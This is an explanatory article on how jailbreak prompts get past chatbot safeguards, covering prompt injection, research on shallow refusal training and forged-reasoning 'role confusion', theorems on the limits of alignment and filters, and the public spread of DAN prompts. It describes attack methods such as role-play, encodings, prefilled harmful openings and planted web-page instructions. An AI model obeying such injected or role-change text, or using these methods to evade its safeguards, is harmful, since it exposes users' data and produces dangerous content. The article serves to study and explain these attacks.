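# Jailbreak prompts: how they override chatbot safeguards, why they circulate publicly, and what attackers gain

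## What a jailbreak is and what it overrides

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI chatbot to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to install software that the manufacturer had blocked. Jailbreaking a chatbot often takes no special access, because the attacker types ordinary text into the same box as every other customer. The chatbot's answer might contain working malware, directions for making a drug, or a crude joke that the company doesn't want associated with its name.

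A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. After this training alone, a model will continue a request for a poison recipe much as it continues a request for a soup recipe. Developers add restrictions afterwards, in several places, and a cleverly worded prompt can be quite effective against some of them but have very little effect on others.

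### Where the restrictions sit

In refusal training, the developer collects sample answers, has people or other AI systems judge which are better, and adjusts the model itself to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. For a dangerous request, the preferred answer is a refusal. Developers also train on known attacks. According to a 2023 account quoted in software developer Simon Willison's archive of posts on jailbreaking (2026), OpenAI used one chatbot to generate attacks on another and added the attacks that worked to ChatGPT's training data.

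This training gives the model a strong habit, not a list of banned topics that a programmer could open and check. The model also has little beyond the conversation to go on, so it cannot confirm that a user who claims to be a nurse is one. A jailbreak prompt leaves the training intact and affects only the conversation in which it is used. Within that conversation, it can lead the model to an answer that the training should have made unlikely, partly because no training set covers every way of asking. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in 2024 that there are "a million and one ways to take the exact same question".

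The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's conversation. The operator may be the model's developer or another company that pays to use the model in its own product, and the user normally never sees the prompt. In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt for Operator, an OpenAI product that used a web browser on a customer's behalf. According to Willison, it ruled out tasks involving weapons, gambling and song lyrics. He guessed that OpenAI included lyrics because it feared the music industry's lawyers. The prompt also required the model to ask before completing a purchase and to ignore any instructions that appeared on the screen.

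The system prompt is plain text, and the model receives it in the same stream as the user's message. A user cannot delete it but can add contradictory text after it. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison uses the term "prompt begging" for pleas like "do not fall for tricks", which he considers "doomed to failure" against determined attackers. System prompts do steer most ordinary conversations, so operators keep writing them.

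A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a version called Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. Its researchers wrote rules for permitted and restricted content, then used them to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers. The classifier for answers rescores the answer with each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a classifier built for those subjects does not block a request for, say, a defamatory article.

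Telling the chatbot to forget its rules has no direct effect on a classifier, which only scores the text. But a request or an answer that is phrased oddly enough may still get a misleadingly low score. An attacker facing both safeguards needs wording that the model can interpret but the classifier scores low, which is harder than getting past either safeguard alone.

Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. The company checks many conversations, along with sign-up and payment details, for patterns that no single message would show. It can then suspend or ban the customer, and no prompt can reverse a ban. An attacker can open another account, but the company's records still contain the jailbreak that worked, and staff can study it.

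These last safeguards apply only when the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The refusal training comes with the files, but the user writes the system prompt, can leave out the classifier and has no account to lose.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or operator did not intend. Willison illustrates it with a translation tool. A programmer writes the instruction "Translate the following into French", and the software adds whatever the user types. If a user types a request to ignore that instruction and write a poem in the style of a pirate, the tool may well write the poem instead of translating the request. The programmer meant the user's text only as material to translate, but the model receives it and the instruction as one continuous text.

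Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, though he did not discover the flaw. He based the name on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website carries them out. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

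In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, rather than in what the user types. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), from Willison's newsletter, describes a user who asks for a summary of a web page containing an instruction to find the user's private data and email it to a stranger. A model with access to the user's files and email may well do it. *LLM01*, an entry in OWASP's list of security risks, describes a milder case in which a job applicant plants text in a résumé so that the employer's model recommends the applicant regardless of the rest of the résumé.

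In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker and wants the forbidden answer, whereas in an indirect injection that person is usually the victim and may have asked only for a summary.

### A dispute over the words

Willison wants to keep the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" separate. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reproduces the wording he settled on in 2024. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. An attack that does not involve joining the two is not prompt injection.

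OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, defines jailbreaking differently. In its early list of risks for applications built on language models, it used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, the kind the user types. According to Real Python, the 2025 edition called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, that edition also treats jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, specifically direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety rules.

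Other writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a type of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST also placed it under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques that can each aid the other. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had long assumed jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection, until a conversation on X changed his mind.

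Much of the disagreement comes from sorting attacks by different features. OWASP sorts them by result. Its definition of prompt injection, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and every jailbreak does that. Willison sorts them by how the application is built because, he argues, developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing will dismiss it as the model vendor's problem and leave their own customers' data exposed.

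Willison's distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection is hard to apply to the system prompt. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions. This meets Willison's test for injection, because the customer's untrusted text competes with the shop's trusted text. But the customer has also bypassed a restriction, which most people would call a jailbreak. The two can overlap in an indirect injection as well, since a planted web page can itself contain a jailbreak.

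In 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list for the third year running. OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes jailbreaks, so the ranking covers them as well as instructions planted in emails. In the following sections, "jailbreak" means an attack on a model's restrictions, whichever safeguard enforces them, and "prompt injection" keeps the broad meaning given above.

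### Measuring success

Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. This rate can depend more on what counts as success than on the attack itself.

In a hypothetical test, a model receives 50 forbidden requests, each tried once with the same jailbreak. It refuses 10 outright and starts to comply with the other 40, but 15 of those answers become vague. An expert finds only 8 of the remaining 25 detailed answers accurate enough to use.

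| What the judge counts as a success | Successes out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | 40 | 80% |
| The answer was detailed and on the subject | 25 | 50% |
| An expert found the answer usable | 8 | 16% |

Every row uses the same model, prompt and answers. The test could accurately be reported as having an 80 percent or a 16 percent success rate, depending on the judging rule, so readers can learn very little from a success rate without knowing the rule behind it.

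The number of attempts matters too. Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers keep trying. If a defence lets through 1 attempt in 100, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and 100 of them from one account may attract attention, but a success rate measured on single attempts still understates a persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

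Published rates also depend on which safeguards were switched on. In May 2025 Anthropic reported how often its models prevented prompt injection attacks while operating a computer. Claude Opus 4 prevented 71 percent of the attacks on its own and 89 percent with additional safeguards, so 29 and 11 percent succeeded. Willison thought one successful attack in ten was still far too many. Without the safeguards, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly better than Opus 4, preventing 74 percent.

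### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a class of behaviours. A universal jailbreak may still fail on another company's model.

Anthropic used a strict definition of a universal jailbreak when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none succeeded. A jailbreak that drew detailed answers to only nine of the questions would not have counted as universal. Willison was disappointed by this goal, since a partial success would also have exposed worrying gaps.

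The right standard depends on the harm. Someone trying to build a chemical weapon needs many answers in sequence, so getting one may not help them much. A narrow jailbreak is enough for someone who wants one piece of malicious code. The label has also become politically important. In June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models, the company argued in its defence that the government had evidence only of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

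### Three questions for every case

A success rate describes how a jailbreak prompt performs in a laboratory, but the prompt's effect in the real world depends on who could obtain it, how long it worked, and what it gave the user.

Some jailbreaks are a paragraph that anyone can copy, but others are hard to share. Willison quotes the journalist Ashlee Vance on a user called HudZah, who loaded his own correspondence and parts lists into a long exchange with Claude and kept pressing until it gave him detailed guidance on building a nuclear fusor, a small device that fuses atoms. A stranger could not simply paste in that whole exchange. Other attacks are limited by access because they work only through the interface that companies provide for programmers, not the ordinary chat window.

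Jailbreaks vary as much in how long they work. In August 2026 Willison described a paper in which researchers jailbroke weaker models into revealing the hidden reasoning of stronger models from the same company. The researchers reported the method to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and afterwards could no longer make it work.

The user's gain from a jailbreak is the hardest of the three to establish, because it must be compared with what the user could have got without one. Researchers call the difference capability gain, or uplift. When Anthropic opened its classifier test to the public in February 2025, one question asked for safety precautions when handling a nerve agent. Willison pasted it, unaltered, into the free chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered confidently and added a disclaimer. He did not check the answer's accuracy, and this was only one of eight questions.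 But on that question, someone who had spent days getting past Claude's safeguards might have gained little that DeepSeek's chatbot was not already giving to anyone who asked.

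## Why a crafted prompt can override a chatbot's training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a change of wording can be enough to make it comply. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some based on experiments with particular models and others on mathematical proofs about simplified ones. Published jailbreaks fall into a few broad families (role-play, false context, unusual encoding and gradual conversation), so a useful explanation has to cover more than one of them. No explanation yet covers them all, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the specific reasons "insufficiently understood".

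### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two causes, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much of the later research starts from this account.

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims agree in most conversations, but a jailbreak turns them into competing objectives. For instance, the prompt might pair a forbidden request with an instruction that is harmless in itself but impossible to follow while refusing. Because training penalises a model for turning down harmless instructions, it has a strong tendency to comply. Once an answer has begun cooperatively, an abrupt refusal is also an unlikely continuation, because ordinary writing rarely reverses itself like that.

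Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can interpret a prompt but its refusal training did not cover prompts of that kind. The model learns from an enormous range of text, including many languages, file formats and codes, while refusal training uses far fewer and more ordinary examples. The model may respond to prompts outside those examples as though the refusal training had not happened.

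Wei and his co-authors tested these ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, all current in spring 2023. They started with 32 harmful requests that the companies had used in their own safety testing and to improve the models. GPT-4 answered 3 percent of them when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. The researchers then tried about thirty ways of rewording the requests. The best combination of techniques worked on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4, and another combination worked on 84 percent with Claude. For every request, at least one rewording worked on each model. The researchers also tested 317 further requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. At least one of the three leading methods worked on 96 percent of these with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude. Their scoring was lenient, since it counted any on-topic answer as a success,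 even an inaccurate one.

The controls are better evidence for the theory than these totals. To test competing objectives, the researchers added style rules that contained no mention of harm but ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 then complied with 25 percent of the requests and Claude with 16 percent. When the researchers reversed the rules to invite an apology, both figures fell to zero, so the extra text alone evidently did not break the safeguard.

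Wei and colleagues tested mismatched generalisation by writing the requests in an encoding that the larger models could read. GPT-4 complied with 34 percent and Claude with 38 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with only 3 percent, mostly because it could not make sense of the input. Of its answers, 91 percent were too muddled to classify. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not solve the problem, since refusal training has to cover each new ability.

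Targeted training works within limits. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, including one that succeeded on three quarters of the requests with GPT-4, but other attacks still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request presented in the role-play that worked on GPT-4, so it had apparently learned to reject the format.

The 2023 success rates are out of date. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports rates of 0 to 4 percent for plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks on six newer OpenAI models, up to the GPT-5 family. Mismatched generalisation, the explanation for why jailbreaks work, has held up better than the prompts themselves, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for it from tests that combined several known techniques. The evidence is still indirect, though, because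 outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial models.

### A refusal a few words deep

Wei's remark about cooperative openings raises the question of why refusal training does not teach a model to stop partway through a bad answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared small chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the same models before safety training. They gave both versions a harmful question with a harmful answer and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each point in the answer. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens, but after that the safety-trained models predicted much as they had before safety training.

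A model can pass ordinary safety tests in this condition. The probability that it writes a given harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safety training has a 60 percent chance of opening its reply cooperatively and, once it has, a 90 percent chance of continuing that way. The chance of both is 54 percent. If training cuts the chance of a cooperative opening to 0.1 percent, the chance of both falls to 0.09 percent, and the model looks safe. But if something else produces the cooperative opening, the model still has a 90 percent chance of continuing.

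Qi and colleagues tested this in both directions, using 330 harmful instructions. They began the answers of the Llama 2 version without safety training with the first words of a refusal, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the words. They then gave the safety-trained chat model the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The table shows the share of its answers that were harmful, before and after an extra round of training that they devised.

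| Harmful tokens supplied | Original Llama 2 chat model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The extra training used 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. Qi explains the problem partly by the fact that nobody would naturally write such examples, since people who write sample answers for training refuse at once. In the later stage of training, when the developer scores the model's own answers, a model that always refuses in its first words never starts a harmful answer, so it doesn't learn to stop partway through one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a more basic cause, the tendency of language models to stay consistent with what they have already written.

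The extra training reduced general usefulness slightly and only partly fixed the problem. Attacks that use automatically optimised text succeeded on 37 percent of the same instructions before the training and 18 percent after it.

Anyone running an open-weight model can write the beginning of its reply, and when Qi's paper appeared, programmers using Anthropic's API could do the same. Ordinary users of a chat window cannot, so their prompts have to work indirectly, by making a cooperative opening more likely.

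Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that once 25 tokens of a harmful answer were in place, refusals fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Models with the kind of extra training that Qi proposed did well at first but refused only about 40 percent of the time after 500 tokens, so the training had moved the weak point further into the answer.

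Zhang and colleagues also inserted the marker that normally opens a chatbot's reply into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal activity there. Using that activity, a simple classifier could separate harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. The model's internal state reflected the harm even while the model went on writing, which suggests that the failure lies in the link between recognising harm and stopping.

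Researchers were still reporting the problem in autumn 2026. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that reason before they answer, such as Gemma4-8B, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls the safety training of current models shallow. That claim may be too broad because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions, the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and many of those models are small. Developers can also use other training methods. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as much as a standard method did.

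### How a model tells who is speaking

The model behind a chatbot receives the system prompt, the user's messages, its own replies and any web pages it opens in one stream, so the surrounding software adds tags to mark which is which. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models identify the source of text largely by how it sounds rather than by its tags, a failure they call role confusion.

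Their test relied on the reasoning that many recent models write out before answering. This reasoning has its own tag, and the model treats its conclusions as trustworthy because it is meant to act on them. The researchers put text written in the style of such reasoning inside a user's message, where it should have carried no special authority. They tried this with 313 harmful requests on the six OpenAI models mentioned above. It succeeded on more than 80 percent of the requests with gpt-oss and o4-mini, and on between 17 and 52 percent with the three sizes of GPT-5.

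The success of forged reasoning depended much more on its style than on the quality of its argument. Forgeries with an absurd justification worked 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those with a plausible one. When the researchers had another model reword the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

Researchers built "role probes" to see what was happening inside the models. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, one at a time, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, the tags made almost no difference. On average, it gave the model's real reasoning an 85 percent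 probability of being reasoning with the original tags, 83 percent with every tag removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

The probe readings also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9 percent for the forgeries that registered least as reasoning to 90 percent for those that registered most. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern for indirect prompt injection. They made 1,000 attempts to get an AI agent to send away a private file by planting a command in a web page, and the success rate rose from 2 to 70 percent as the command registered more strongly as the user's own words. So some jailbreaks and some injections seem to share a mechanism. It may also explain why long system prompts become less effective, since a sentence registered less as a system prompt the further along the text it appeared, even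 when the researchers inserted fresh tags.

The rewording experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because it deliberately changed the style while keeping the argument the same, though rewording can alter other things too. The probes covered four open-weight models of moderate size. The attack tests covered only OpenAI models, up to the GPT-5 family, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Role confusion also applies only to prompts that imitate a more trusted source, and many jailbreaks don't.

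A developer can train a model to reject forgeries of a known type, but Ye and colleagues expect developers to fall behind, since each new phrasing needs its own training. A model that learns to discount anything resembling its own reasoning will also discount its real reasoning.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

All these findings concern particular models, and a developer might hope that better training would remove the weaknesses one by one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove something more general. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

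P = α × P(ill-behaved) + (1 − α) × P(well-behaved)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Safety training makes α very small. By the theorem, if α is above zero and the two components differ enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component.

The reason is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds it is a multiplication:

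new odds = old odds × (probability of the prompt under the ill-behaved component ÷ its probability under the well-behaved one)

The prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. As an invented example, suppose the ill-behaved component starts with odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from that component as from the other. Each sentence then doubles the odds.

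| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |

After ten doublings the odds are about even, and five more sentences raise them to about 32 to 1. This shift follows from how conditional probabilities work in a mixture, so it doesn't require persuading the model.

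Better training helps less than one might expect. In the theorem, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The symbol β measures how strongly an average sentence favours the ill-behaved component (ln 2, or about 0.69, for a doubling), and ε is how close the model comes to that component's level of misbehaviour. With α at one in a thousand and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 15 sentences. If training makes the ill-behaved component another thousand times rarer, the number rises only to about 25.

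Further theorems show that a protective system prompt lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. They also cover conversations, where the chatbot's early refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Safety training must have left some of the bad behaviour in place, because if α is zero, doubling the odds leaves them at zero. The ill-behaved component must remain ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and the chatbot must accept a long enough prompt. The framework also assumes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour. The proof guarantees misbehaviour only in the next sentence, not throughout a long, useful answer.

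The most demanding assumption is that the components stay distinguishable. Anyone can divide a model's output on paper into a better part and a worse part, but the simple formula also requires each further sentence of the prompt to favour the worse part by at least a fixed average amount. If that advantage shrinks as the prompt grows, the formula no longer applies.

The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists but does not give attackers a practical way to find it. The proof constructs the prompt from sentences drawn from the ill-behaved component, which nobody can separate out of a real model. However, Wolf and colleagues approximated that component with a second model that they had trained to behave badly. Text from the second model changed the behaviour of a Llama 2 chat model within a few sentences, about as fast as the theory predicted. The behaviours they tested were a personality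 trait and a political attitude, so the result provides little evidence about whether the same approach would extract accurate technical instructions.

The theorem doesn't cover external classifiers either, since it describes only the text the model produces. One of the paper's results is that an attacker needs only a slightly longer prompt to overcome a system that generates several answers and releases the best-behaved one. But unlike a classifier, which can block every answer, that system always releases one.

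### What filters can and cannot guarantee

Wei and his co-authors argued that a filter weaker than the model it protects will miss some attacks because it cannot interpret them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this argument for filters that read each prompt and run much faster than the model. Filters are usually designed this way because a slow one would delay every answer and add to its cost.

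The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers devised in the 1990s for sending messages that nobody can open early. Solving the puzzle means taking a number r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers whose product is n. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. If the number of squarings, t, is large enough, the model has time to finish them but the filter does not. The theorem is that, for some models, an attacker can hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell such prompts from innocent ones.

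The conclusion depends on the puzzles being as hard as cryptographers think, which is a standard but unproved assumption. It also concerns a model that the researchers designed to check each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solve it and carry out what it finds. The researchers acknowledge that this behaviour may look contrived, but they argue that an outside body, such as a regulator, would want a filter that works without knowledge of a model's internals, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how often a particular filter fails on a particular chatbot.

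Their theorem on output filters, which check answers instead of prompts, is stronger in one way because it holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, an output filter is trivial to build.

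Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further than the proofs, concluding that there will seemingly always be a way past any safeguards a company builds. The researchers' paper, given a milder title when it appeared at a conference, is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). It concludes that effective filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internal workings. The proofs leave open whether a filter with both would succeed. Zhang's measurements of internal activity give some reason for optimism, but they cover only particular models and don't guarantee protection against a determined attacker.

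Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model able to produce any text, a filter can enforce a rule perfectly only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a rule against any program that would do harm when run does not, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. When a rule fails the condition, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts, however much computing power it has.

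Those infinitely many mistakes may all be on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so a filter with no guarantee can still be accurate enough to be useful. A later section covers tests of how accurate real classifiers are. If no filter can enforce a rule perfectly, Amer and colleagues recommend that whoever writes the rule also state what error rate is tolerable, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker.

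## The DAN prompts and a year of public sharing, 2022–2023

People were jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, 30 November 2022, months before researchers could explain why jailbreaks worked. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened the day after the release, as Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. Users posted the prompts that had worked for them, and within weeks one of those prompts was known as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".

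A DAN prompt instructed ChatGPT to play a different AI that didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Vice reported that users got curse words, slurs and conspiracy theories out of it. Neowin, summarising a CNBC report, said the output also included violent and sexual content, and information from after 2021, when the chatbot's knowledge ended. ChatGPT had no internet access at the time, so it had no source for anything that recent. Typical DAN prompts instructed it to make up answers it didn't have, so some of the supposedly unlocked knowledge was fiction.

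Accounts differ on who wrote the first DAN prompt. Business Insider interviewed an electrical engineering student who posted one in December 2022 after about an hour's work. The student had seen other users making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, because the restrictions also seemed to block harmless content. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet trends, credits a different user with the first guide, on 15 December, and Neowin credits several Reddit users. The confusion is unsurprising, since anyone could alter the text and repost it under a new version number. In March 2024 people were still posting TikTok videos of themselves flirting with a spoken version of DAN. According to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, this version seems to descend from a prompt of early 2023.

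### Collecting 1,405 jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the fullest record of that first year in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

| Platform | Sources | Prompts collected | Jailbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord servers (group chats) | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
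| Prompt-collection websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Jailbreaks make up 9 percent of the collected prompts, but this figure doesn't measure how common they were among shared prompts. The researchers kept only the jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT, 176 from more than 163,000 posts, while two of the websites supplied more than 12,000 ordinary prompts.

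To identify jailbreaks, the researchers relied mostly on the people who posted them. They took posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks and everything posted in places devoted to jailbreaking. They also reviewed by hand the prompts that their software had extracted from Reddit and Discord. As a check, three people separately labelled a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

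Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection for *JailbreaksOverTime*, but they called its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. Both teams could be right, because the 0.925 measures how much the three labellers agreed with one another, not how much they agreed with the tags. The count of 1,405 is therefore best read as the number of prompts that users presented as jailbreaks.

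### Who shared them, and where

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of them (about 79 percent) had done so only once. The researchers concluded that most sharers were amateurs whose prompts might not work. Commenters often discussed whether the prompts worked.

Twenty-eight accounts were more persistent, refining and posting jailbreaks over periods of more than 100 days, about nine each on average. They made up 3.5 percent of the accounts but may have supplied as much as 18 percent of the prompts. The most prolific was a Discord user who posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers between February and October 2023. This user quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

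Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62 and 100 percent of each month's jailbreaks, but from September the websites supplied more than 75 percent. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to users who had begun to package a jailbreak with a model on the websites, as a kind of ready-made service, and were increasingly using the older forums to advertise it.

The evidence for a general move to websites is weaker than those percentages suggest. Two of the three websites contributed no prompts after June 2023, so every website prompt in the study from September onwards came from the third. That site's rapid growth might reflect a wider change in habits or just its own popularity.

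### Families of prompts

Users copied and altered one another's prompts, so many of the 1,405 jailbreaks were variants of the same text. Shen and colleagues measured how similar each pair was by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs above a similarity threshold and used a standard algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups, which the paper calls "communities".

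About nine in ten of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these groups appeared in only two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread because users copy what works, and that the rest soon disappear. Their tests support this only weakly. A sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups succeeded 64 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 69 percent for prompts from the large ones, so luck and an early start may have mattered as much as quality.

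The group built around the original DAN prompt was the earliest and spread most widely. Its first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the guide that Know Your Meme describes, so the collection evidently doesn't include the earliest DAN prompts. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month after that first prompt. The group stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

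Later groups were more elaborate. The second to attract wide attention combined several kinds of deception, and its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN group. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI introduced more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. The extra length may not have helped, because the researchers found no statistically significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

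When the researchers mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks fell close to ordinary requests for ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter that judged prompts by their general meaning would have had trouble telling the two apart.

New groups usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, since its Discord users asked one another not to post the prompts in public, where OpenAI might notice them.

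### How often the prompts worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took 13 categories of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, from malware to legal advice. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each category and reviewed the questions by hand. Then they chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and put every question to the model five times with each prompt:

13 categories × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 groups × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples

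They ran this test on six models. GPT-3.5 was the original model behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 was its successor, and PaLM 2 was Google's. The other three, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna, were small open-weight models. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak for comparison.

| Model | Asked plainly | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
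| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

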